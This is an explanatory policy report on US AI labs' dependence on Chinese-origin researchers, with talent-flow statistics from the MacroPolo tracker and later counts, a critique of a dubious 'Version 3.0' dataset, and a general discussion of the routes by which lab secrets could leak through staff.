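# US AI labs' dependence on researchers from China and the risk of technology leaking through staff

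## The path from Chinese universities to US labs, and what a researcher knows

The US frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, employ many researchers who grew up or studied in China. These labs include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When Meta launched its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named eleven new researchers. All eleven were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan), which cites a company memo on the hires. Officials in Washington and some people inside the labs fear that unpublished know-how is leaking through staff to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. How far that fear is justified depends partly on who these researchers are, how they reached the labs, and what they know and can carry away.

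### From a first degree to a job at a lab

The usual path begins with a bachelor's degree at a strong Chinese university. The Washington Post checked the LinkedIn profiles of Meta's recruits for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). Seven of the eleven had been undergraduates in China, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, before continuing in the United States. Metz and Tan also counted seven, but by birthplace, so the two groups may not be the same people.

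The student then does a US doctorate, spending several years on research under one supervisor. During the doctorate, the student takes internships in company research groups, usually for a few months each. These give the company time to assess a possible recruit and let the student work on computing clusters that few universities can afford. The student then takes a permanent job and often moves between labs afterwards.

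The public career histories of three of Meta's eleven illustrate this path, which is ordinary for the field. Ji Lin took a degree in electronic engineering at Tsinghua, then a master's and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and worked or interned at Adobe Research, OmniML and Nvidia before joining OpenAI, according to Nvidia's *Ji Lin* page. Tech Buzz China's *REN Hongyu (任泓宇)* (2026) reports that Hongyu Ren went from Peking University to a Stanford doctorate, with internships at Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Apple, and then led post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, for several OpenAI models. According to Tech Buzz China's *YU Jiahui (余家辉)* (2026), Jiahui Yu interned at firms in China and the US, including the Chinese companies Megvii and Baidu, took his doctorate at the University of Illinois, and worked at Google DeepMind and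 OpenAI.

By the time a frontier lab hires someone like this, they have usually lived in the United States for years and learned much of what they know about large models there. They also have to go through the US immigration system, first to study and then to work, and this has become harder. Metz and Tan report that Chinese researchers often struggle to get visas, and avoid leaving the United States for fear that officials will not let them back in.

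### Why the labs recruit there

China educates a large share of the world's strong AI researchers, and the United States does not produce enough of its own to fill the jobs. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?*, a 2025 brief from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues for recruiting abroad because of that shortage. ITIF also calls the contest for talent largely zero-sum, since a researcher who moves to the United States is one that China does not have. This is true only while the researcher stays, but so far most have stayed.

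Frontier labs also face a narrower shortage. A large training run passes trillions of words through thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can pay for one, so only their staff have experience fixing what goes wrong at that scale. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told the Post that the pool of people able to push the field forward is limited. Labs therefore hire from each other. Of Meta's eleven hires, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame, according to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*.

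Pay reflects the scarcity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Zuckerberg said many of the published numbers were inaccurate, but agreed that the best people command a premium. Avi Goldfarb, who studies AI at the University of Toronto's business school, told the Post that such a sum might make sense because Meta's 2024 profit was $62.4 billion, so a person who raised it by a tenth would add more than $6 billion. He added that nobody yet knows whether AI will pay off on that scale. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says, in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), that pay packages in Silicon Valley are frequently double or triple those in China, although Chinese firms are catching up.

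### Origin, citizenship and ancestry

Public argument about these researchers runs together several groups that overlap only in part.

| Term | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-born | Birthplace | Present citizenship; place of education |
| Chinese-origin researcher | A first degree from a university in China | Citizenship; birthplace |
| Chinese national | Citizenship of the People's Republic of China | Where the person studied; whether they live permanently in the US |
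| American of Chinese descent | US citizenship and family ancestry | Whether the person has ever lived in China |
| Foreign person (US export law) | Broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee | Which country the person comes from |

A researcher's category can change over a career. Someone from Wuhan who studied at Tsinghua arrives at MIT as a Chinese national and a foreign person. If they get a green card (permanent residence), they stop being a foreign person but remain a Chinese national. If they later become a US citizen, they lose their Chinese citizenship, because China does not recognise dual nationality. Their birthplace and first degree stay the same. Most datasets on AI talent use the first degree, because people list it on their public profiles but rarely list their citizenship. These counts include many US citizens and miss Chinese nationals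 who left China before university.

Counting researchers by ancestry is even less precise. Times Higher Education describes a Stanford study of scientists who went home to China, in which a returnee is "an ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China". Under this definition, an American born in Ohio to Chinese parents who takes a post in Shanghai would count as having returned. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 made a cruder error in *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a story about alleged Chinese spies in US labs. It took an estimate of how many top AI researchers in the US come from China and presented it as the share of lab employees who "are Chinese". The estimate did not measure the labs' workforces or record citizenship.

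The legal categories in the table don't predict what a person would do with a secret, and they can miss the person they seem designed to catch. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room. He is a Saudi citizen and a US permanent resident, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, and he has pleaded not guilty. Export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a rule limited to foreign persons would not have applied to him. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that traced the threat to Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

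### What can leak

Labs guard their model weights most closely, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, says the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Whoever copies it gets the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Nobody can memorise that much data, so a thief has to move the file out of the company's systems, which Toner calls non-trivial but possible.

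The next largest item is the code that prepares data, spreads training across thousands of chips and serves the model to customers. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, which a thief also has to copy. Toner adds training datasets and chip designs, but notes that chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes training or running a model cheaper or better. Toner says one may take only a few sentences to write down, perhaps just one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), divides such methods into those that improve the main training run, those that refine a model afterwards, and those that make a finished model run faster or answer better. It reports that across language models from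 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, a lab that kept up with the best methods would get about 2.8 times as much out of the same chips each year. Such gains would be useful to a Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips.

The RAND team also compare a stolen method with a stolen model. A stolen model works at once, but a stolen method can be used in every model the recipient trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have improved each later one. However, the recipient needs the chips, data and engineers to use a method, and some methods lose their value within weeks because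 others find them independently.

How hard it is to keep an algorithmic secret depends on its size, how many staff need it for their work, where it is written down, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. Being important does not make a secret easier to keep. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is compact enough to explain in a conversation at a party.

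Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down, such as a sense of which failing experiment deserves another week. It isn't stored in files, so it moves when the person moves. Lee gives the example of knowing which research questions are the most useful, and says tacit knowledge is the mechanism she would worry about strategically.

Finally, researchers know about a lab's plans, such as what it intends to train next, which ideas it has dropped, when it will release a model and who it is negotiating with. The charges against the OpenAI engineer concern this kind of material. Investigators reportedly found recordings of dozens of company meetings on his personal computer, including one with representatives of a foreign government.

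### Three routes through people

An insider is someone whose job gives them legitimate access to a company's secrets. The most obvious way for an insider to leak technology is to copy files and take them. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Employees may steal for themselves or for someone who pays them. An intelligence service can also select and train an agent who then gets hired by a lab as a strong candidate. Anything stored as a file can be stolen, including model weights. Copying tends to leave records on company systems, which help investigators, so prosecutions are a poor guide to how much leaks in ways that leave fewer records. Toner warns that state employment law may discourage the close vetting and monitoring that would catch more theft.

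Employees can be talked or pressured into giving away secrets they never meant to reveal. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. He describes it starting at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. Later signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive work, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep things quiet. O'Neill was advising executives, but researchers are in one respect easier to draw out, because their field prizes open discussion and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a researcher may not know which technical details the employer regards as protected.

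An adversary can pressure someone in steps, first persuading them to do a small favour that seems harmless, then revealing that it was a serious breach, possibly a crime, and threatening to report it unless they keep helping. In extreme cases, the adversary also threatens relatives. A government can more easily reach relatives who live on its own territory, so a researcher with parents in China may face pressure that a colleague with parents in Ohio does not, regardless of either one's citizenship. The researcher is therefore a more likely target, which is a reason to offer them protection rather than treat them with suspicion.

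There is little evidence on how common such approaches are. The twenty specialists in the RAND study put recruitment and manipulation of people at the top of their concerns, but this was based on their judgment rather than a count of cases. The labs are spending money on the problem. According to workforce data cited by Ma, by mid-November 2026 Anthropic had hired 33 people that year for counterintelligence work, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine.

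The third route is a lawful job change. Shengjia Zhao, one of Meta's eleven, had co-written the original ChatGPT research paper and worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In July 2025 Meta made him chief scientist of the new lab, Fortune (2025) reported, and he was one of more than a dozen OpenAI employees to join Meta's AI unit within two months. Meta was entitled to hire him for that experience, but not to ask him for OpenAI's documents. Methods that a person remembers and half takes for common knowledge fall between the two. Former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and their specialists rated this channel as open even to the weakest class of attacker, a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000. It works the same way whether the next employer is in California or Hangzhou. Non-disclosure agreements and exit interviews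 help a little.

Suspicion can itself lead researchers to leave. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote in 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's "anti-China statements".

Hacking differs from all three routes because the intruder breaks into a company's systems without needing an employee's cooperation. Metz and Tan cite the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system to support the fear that Chinese nationals could steal secrets, but a hacker carried it out, and they do not connect the hacker with China. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, needs neither an insider nor a break-in, since the copier can sign up as a customer. Toner explains that it can speed up a rival's training but cannot yield the model itself. The US labs' complaints about distillation concern Chinese companies' accounts, not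 the labs' own staff.

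## How many top AI researchers in the US come from China

There is no public count of Chinese-origin researchers at the frontier labs. Almost all the percentages in newspapers and policy papers come from counts of people who publish at academic conferences, and most come from one project, the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute, released the tracker in 2020, updated it in 2023 and has since closed. It found that 27% of top-tier researchers at US institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university in 2019, and 38% did in 2022. The Economist repeated the analysis for 2025 and found roughly 35%. The best available estimate for people who publish is a little over a third, but the share at the labs could be quite different.

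### How the tracker works

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) samples researchers from one event, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which many in the field regard as its top conference. In 2022 NeurIPS received 10,411 papers and accepted about a quarter of them. MacroPolo calls researchers with accepted papers "top-tier", meaning roughly the best fifth of the field. The label is loose, because the fifth is a share of the papers submitted to NeurIPS and leaves out researchers who submitted none.

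MacroPolo's staff picked papers at random and traced everyone named on them, because looking up every author would have taken too long. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, this gave 675 authors from 175 papers for 2019 and 867 authors from 186 papers for 2022. The staff used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to record where each person earned a first degree and did graduate work, their employer, where it was headquartered, the country they worked in, and whether they were still a student. The tracker uses the location of the first degree as a proxy for origin, and counts Hong Kong as part of China but Taiwan separately.

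The totals include graduate students, so a doctoral student at Berkeley with one accepted paper counts as a top-tier researcher at a US institution. National totals go by where the employer has its headquarters, so researchers at Microsoft's lab in Beijing and Google DeepMind in London count as working for US institutions. The European group is large, as MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* notes that most of Europe's top-tier researchers outside universities work for American companies. Every author counts equally, whether they led the work or appear fifteenth in a list of twenty.

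MacroPolo's 2022 data support only the conclusion that Chinese-origin and American researchers were about equally common at US institutions, at 38% and 37%. The round's best-known finding is that the Chinese-origin group had overtaken the American one, but the one-point gap amounts to fewer than four of the about 364 people in the sample who worked at US institutions. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points for statements about all NeurIPS authors, and a somewhat larger one for subgroups. Seven points is the margin for a random sample of 186 papers. A sample of 867 unrelated people would have a smaller margin, but co-authors often share an employer and a university, so the larger margin is appropriate.

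A different measure would have produced different national totals. MacroPolo used conference papers instead of citation counts because survey articles attract citations easily and some groups of authors cite each other to inflate their numbers. Studies that use citations tend to credit China with a much larger share of AI research, especially when they set a low bar and include more than 100,000 papers. Using a much higher bar, MacroPolo traced all 955 people who wrote the papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation in 2022, roughly the top 2%, and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

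### The figures for 2019, 2022 and 2025

In 2019 Chinese-origin researchers made up 29% of the authors, compared with 20% for people with a US first degree and 17% for those with a European one. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers had left China. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found 56% of them in the United States and 34% in China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, put the share at Chinese institutions that year at 37%. Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment, helped build MacroPolo's original tracker.

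Three years later, the Chinese-origin share had risen to 47%. The share of all authors at US institutions had fallen from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%.

Journalists at The Economist did the count for the 2025 conference because MacroPolo no longer existed. *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers with almost 4,000 authors, using AI and manual search to find where the authors had studied. This sample size gives a margin of error of about four points. Of the authors, 51% had a first degree from China and 12% had one from the United States. Nine of the ten universities that had taught the most authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua alone accounted for 4% of all authors, and the leading American university, MIT, for 1%.

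| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | almost 4,000 |
| Chinese first degree, all authors | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese first degree, authors at US institutions | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| US first degree, authors at US institutions | 31% | 37% | 35% |
| Chinese-origin authors at US institutions, as a share of all authors (worked out) | 16% | 16% | 11% |
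| Share of Chinese-origin authors who are at US institutions | 56% | 34% (worked out) | 22% (worked out) |

The table contains two percentages that people often confuse. The share of US-based researchers who came from China rose and then levelled off at a little over a third, while the share of China's researchers who are in the United States has fallen steeply. MacroPolo published the second figure for 2019, but Sheehan and Zhuang say the 2022 study did not give an equivalent, so the 2022 figure has to be calculated.

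In 2022, about a third of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample were at US institutions. US institutions had 42% of all authors, and 38% of those were of Chinese origin, which is 16% of the whole sample. Chinese-origin researchers made up 47% of the sample, and 16 divided by 47 is 34%. The same method gives 55% for 2019, close to the 56% that MacroPolo counted directly. The Economist puts the share of Chinese-origin authors who remained in China at 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Together with the estimated US shares, that leaves 8% and 10% for the rest of the world, consistent with the 10% in the 2019 data.

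Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions made up 16% of NeurIPS authors in both 2019 and 2022, while the number working in China grew. The US group also grew in absolute terms because the conference was expanding so fast. Multiplying accepted papers by the average number of authors in each sample and by the group's share gives about 900 author places in 2019 and about 2,000 in 2022. In 2025, when NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers according to KrASIA, the figure was a little under 4,000. The number of people will have grown more slowly, since prolific authors fill several places each and author lists have been getting longer. Still, these counts show no sign of a mass departure, and Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 Chinese-origin authors found 87 still at US institutions.

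The growth inside China has several causes. *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a 2024 New York Times article carried by WRAL TechWire, reports that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, over 300 of them at its most elite universities. Damien Ma, who ran MacroPolo, told the Times that many of these programmes teach industrial applications and have little to do with the generative AI that American companies were building. The Economist reports that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Some of the rise therefore reflects these incentives, and the figures cannot separate that from a rise in ability.

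The Economist also projects that by 2028 top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one. Repeating the change between 2022 and 2025 gives roughly that ratio, about 46% to 22%. But this extrapolates from three data points, one of them from the middle of the pandemic.

### What the US would lose

The same numbers give a rough measure of dependence. If every Chinese-origin researcher at a US institution in 2022, 16% of the total, had moved to a Chinese one, the US share would have fallen from 42% to 26% and the Chinese share would have risen from 28% to 44%. The US would have gone from leading by 14 points to trailing by 18.

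While Washington was debating visa limits for Chinese students, MacroPolo used the 2019 data to estimate what would happen if everyone affected returned to the country of their first degree. The United States would have lost 29% of its top-tier researchers and China would have more than doubled its number, but the US would have stayed ahead, with its lead cut to about a third of its former size. By 2022, the same departures would have put China first. In the 2025 figures, China already leads the US by 37% to 32%, and the departures would widen that to about 48% to 21%.

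A milder version of the 2019 exercise covered only Chinese students. Cancelling their visas would have removed 32% of the top-tier AI students in the United States and more than tripled the number in China.

These calculations describe an extreme case that no visa rule could bring about. The tracker records first degrees, so the 16% includes US citizens and green-card holders, whom a visa ban would not affect. Others would go to Canada or Britain. The calculations also assume that people would do equally good work after moving, despite having different colleagues and, for most of them, worse access to advanced chips. They leave out the effect on the Americans who had worked with them. They are useful mainly for comparing one year with another, and US dependence on this group is large in every round. Even in 2025, US institutions would lose about a third of their NeurIPS authors if this group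 left.

### Moves to the US from all countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics, gives a more alarming figure, an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US, with an 80% fall in the last year alone. This figure covers arrivals of every nationality, so it doesn't show how many Chinese researchers are staying away. It also comes from a dataset, compiled by the firm Zeki, that identifies talent only outside China. A student who leaves Beijing for a US doctorate before publishing anything would probably first appear in it as a researcher in America, so the move would not be counted.

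The percentages are based on net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so a fall can reflect more people leaving as well as fewer coming. On a twelve-month rolling average, net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. Calculated from the percentages, it was about 240 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. Net flow into the United States was still positive in 2025, unlike in Canada, Germany and India. But several years at the 2025 level would hardly change the total of 220,520 AI authors and inventors whom the dataset places in the United States.

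The AI Index adds that the United States is still home to more AI talent than any other country, but China is missing from that comparison too. Digital Science, a data firm whose figures The Economist uses, counts more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. Neither claim is good evidence about the few thousand people who could work at a frontier lab.

### The doubtful "Version 3.0"

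A third set of tracker figures has appeared since MacroPolo closed, and it is almost certainly not MacroPolo's work. When the think tank shut down, it posted a notice that its website was an archive and that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". The notice was still on one of the archived pages when a copy was saved in December 2025. Yet the same site now has a page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled Version 3.0, with what is presented as new conference data. Its main claim is that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions and only 11% remain in China.

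The real data contradict this wherever the two can be compared. Version 3.0 says that China kept 16% of its top researchers in 2019, but the original study found 34%. It says US institutions employ 59% of elite researchers today, but that was the 2019 figure, and it had dropped to 42% by 2022. It puts the Chinese-origin share of all researchers at 38%, below the 47% MacroPolo had already reported. In the real data, 38% is the Chinese-origin share of researchers inside the United States in 2022, and the 11% matches the 2019 figure for authors at Chinese institutions. Somebody may have taken numbers from the earlier rounds and relabeled them.

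The page also contradicts itself. It lists 9,087 accepted papers from NeurIPS and two other large conferences, ICML and ICLR, but only 4,622 unique researchers from those papers. At the four or five authors per paper found in the 2022 sample, each researcher would have co-written about nine of the papers on average. Elsewhere the page attributes the same 4,622 people to NeurIPS alone. It also says that the analysis excludes "purely industry authors where possible", which would remove most of the people at the frontier labs. The real tracker included company researchers and recorded them as such.

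An older article on the site, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, has also changed. It is dated 9 June 2020 and credited to three people who worked on the original study, but it discusses authors from NeurIPS 2024. The article MacroPolo published that day has the 56% and 34% figures for 2019. People who knew the tracker well do not seem to have heard of a third edition. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang described only the 2019 and 2022 editions, and The Economist compared its own 2025 count with the same two.

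The numbers spread easily because people trusted the web address. Time had linked to the same site for the real finding that the share of top researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. A reader who visits the site today finds a claim that China's hold on its talent is weakening. In July 2026, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), a Just Security article by export control specialists, attributed both the 38% and the 72% to MacroPolo. Myers (2026) repeated the 72% and the 59% in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, a policy summary published the same month.

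The error is large enough to affect policy. Combined, the Version 3.0 figures would mean that 46% of researchers at US institutions came from China, but the real counts put the share at 35% to 38%. They would also mean that the United States attracts nearly three-quarters of China's best researchers, when the true share was about a third in 2022 and is now closer to a fifth.

### From conference authors to lab staff

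NeurIPS authors include professors, students and engineers at chip companies, but the people whose knowledge worries Washington work at a handful of firms that publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. A researcher who leaves Stanford for a secretive lab and stops publishing drops out of the tracker. The Economist acknowledges this problem in its own count and adds that China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage its researchers to publish. Part of the fall in the US share, from 42% to 32%, could therefore come from American secrecy rather than from researchers leaving the country. The effect on the Chinese-origin share within the labs is unclear, because it depends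 on whether Chinese-origin researchers join secretive labs more or less often than their colleagues.

The few direct figures on lab staff differ widely. The Economist looked up 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15%, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is far below a third, but the list included marketing, design and leadership staff. If half the people listed were researchers, and all 72 were among them, 30% of the researchers would have a degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list for Meta's superintelligence lab described half the researchers as from China, which might refer to birthplace, citizenship or schooling. Metz and Tan report a joke told to new recruits in Meta's AI division, that they should know two languages, the company's in-house programming language and Mandarin. They also report that Meta received about 6,300 approvals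 in 2025 for H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, but that total covers the whole company and every nationality.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. It presents this figure alongside MacroPolo's conference data but gives no source for it. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70% of a different group, leading US-based AI researchers, were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. Many foreign-born engineers are US citizens, so the lab figure does not support the paper's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals would shut most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. The figure also covers Indians, Canadians and Europeans, so it doesn't show how many staff come from China.

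A definite count would require staff records broken down by citizenship, immigration status and place of education. Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public, and no frontier lab reports its research staff by nationality.

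## Who stayed in the US and who went back

Most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there. The best evidence is a follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang on the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were at a US institution. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Few people go back, but several of those who did now lead AI work at large Chinese companies, and such moves became more common in 2025 and 2026.

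### The 100 researchers six years on

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for US companies, 40 were professors at US universities, and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Many had moved from universities into industry. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven big technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three of the 87 had founded start-ups in the United States.

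Thirteen departures from a group of 100 over six years is a little over 2% a year. Sheehan and Zhuang compare this with Chinese students who earn US doctorates, around 90% of whom have historically stayed. The margin of error for 100 people is about seven points, so the group's 87% stay rate is not measurably different. Sheehan and Zhuang still call the result perhaps surprising, because other studies had found growing numbers of Chinese-origin researchers leaving the United States in many fields.

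The follow-up has an advantage over the conference counts because it traces the same people whether or not they still publish, so someone who joined a secretive lab in 2021 is still counted. But everyone in the group had reached the United States before the pandemic, and people who arrived in 2023 may behave differently. Also, if Sheehan and Zhuang kept MacroPolo's rule of assigning researchers to the country where their employer is headquartered, a researcher who moved to Microsoft's lab in Beijing would count as having stayed.

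The Economist gives a much higher return rate. Its figures, reported in *归国者*, a Business Times article on returnees, show that 12% of Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad had gone back to China in 2019, and 28% had by 2025. The comparison is between authors at a conference in different years, so the 2025 group includes many younger people who finished their degrees recently. It covers degrees from Britain or Australia as well as the United States. It also leaves out anyone who stopped publishing, as many staff at American labs have, which probably pushes the return rate up. This figure and the lower one could both be right if established researchers tend to stay and new graduates go home more often. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in the US and 30% return to China, which is only one student's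 impression but is close to The Economist's figure.

The newest count is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026), by Damien Ma, who used to run MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang. It covers 10,280 people, about 40% of the authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The 69% is not a return rate, because most of these people probably never left. Ma also found that the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States had risen by four points since 2022, whereas in The Economist's smaller sample it fell from 38% to 35%.

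IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, which covers the same study, reports that 30 Chinese researchers work in the US for every one who made "the reverse move" to China. Because the article is about China's trouble attracting foreigners, the ratio probably compares Chinese researchers in the US with American researchers in China and doesn't count returnees. IANS also relays the caution that many people in the 2025 data chose to study or work in the US years ago, before the latest visa restrictions and research cuts.

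The United States may be losing more Chinese researchers because they never come than because they leave. A careers adviser at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that about half of its engineering graduates applied for US doctorates before the pandemic, and that only around 20% do now. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that the drop in applicants may be a bigger problem than the departures, since fewer doctoral students now means fewer postdocs and professors later. Studies that follow people already in the country cannot measure this decline.

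### The ten who returned, and the moves since 2025

Sheehan and Zhuang describe the careers of nine of the ten returnees. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and two founded companies.

One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and then earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. He also worked at Google Brain and Meta, according to The Business Times. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models, which anyone can download and many American start-ups now build on. If Yang had stayed in the United States, the follow-up would have found that 88% of the group stayed instead of 87%, but China might have one fewer of its leading AI companies.

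It is hard to say how much of Moonshot's success depended on Yang, and someone else might have built a similar company with the same investors. But the case shows why the US can lose a lot even when most researchers stay, since a few people make far more difference than the average researcher.

The following four moves all took place in July 2026 or earlier, and all four people had worked on important projects at Google or OpenAI.

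| Researcher | Work at the US company | Move to China |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | 17 years at Google, on machine translation and Gemini; research vice president at Google DeepMind | ByteDance, February 2025, as head of basic research in its Seed AI division |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI, on agents that operate a computer or write research reports | Tencent, late 2025, as chief AI scientist |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind, on reinforcement learning for Gemini | Alibaba, January 2026, to work on its Qwen models |
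| Tian Yonglong | Google DeepMind until May 2024, then OpenAI, on models that handle images | Tencent, July 2026, to develop models that combine images and text |

Most of these details come from The Business Times and a South Korean newspaper article on returning researchers (이, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 '귀환 가속'*). The sources give different dates for Yao's move. The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team* says he left OpenAI in September 2025, while the Korean article says he moved to Tencent in December, so he may have left OpenAI some time before Tencent announced his new job. This Yao is not the Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic for Google. By September 2026 Tian was running multimodal models for Tencent's Hunyuan family, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026),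 which relied on another outlet's report.

Some researchers leave to start companies. Jiang Xu worked at OpenAI from 2019 to 2023, and the InstructGPT paper and the GPT-4 technical report both list him as an author. In 2024 he founded a robotics company in Shenzhen. Others turn down American jobs. In 2023 Pan Zizheng, who had just finished a doctorate, chose DeepSeek, then an obscure start-up in Hangzhou, over staying at Nvidia.

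These moves all became news because the people were prominent, so they can't show how common such moves are. The nearest thing to a count comes from three headhunters in China and San Francisco, who told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped 30-odd researchers move from the US to China in the previous 12 months, compared with fewer than ten the year before. The rise is steep, but it covers only the moves they handled and could partly reflect growth in their business. Some researchers also move without a headhunter. Even if the true number were several times larger, it would be small compared with the thousands of Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions.

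### Where DeepSeek's authors had worked

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where people in the United States went, while Zegart and Johnston (2025), two scholars linked to Stanford, looked at where a Chinese company's researchers had been. Their paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covers the 223 people who wrote the five papers DeepSeek published between January 2024 and February 2025. They found a work or study history for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 (24%) had at some point had an American one.

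Thirty-one of the 49 had a US affiliation for only one year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more. Fifteen were still at US institutions in 2025, and the other 34 (69%) had left.

The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two more DeepSeek papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Careers were known for 271, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some US affiliation, and most are now in China. Hoover also reports that "among internationally mobile contributors, 70.3 percent ended up in China".

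Hoover's summary does not give the number of people behind the 70.3%. Johnston and Zegart must have used a group other than the 126 people with an affiliation outside China (271 minus 145) or the 80 with US ties, because no whole number of people in either group gives 70.3%. The nearest shares are 69.8% and 70.6% for the first group and 70% for the second. The smallest group that would give 70.3% is 37 people, of whom 26 would have ended up in China.

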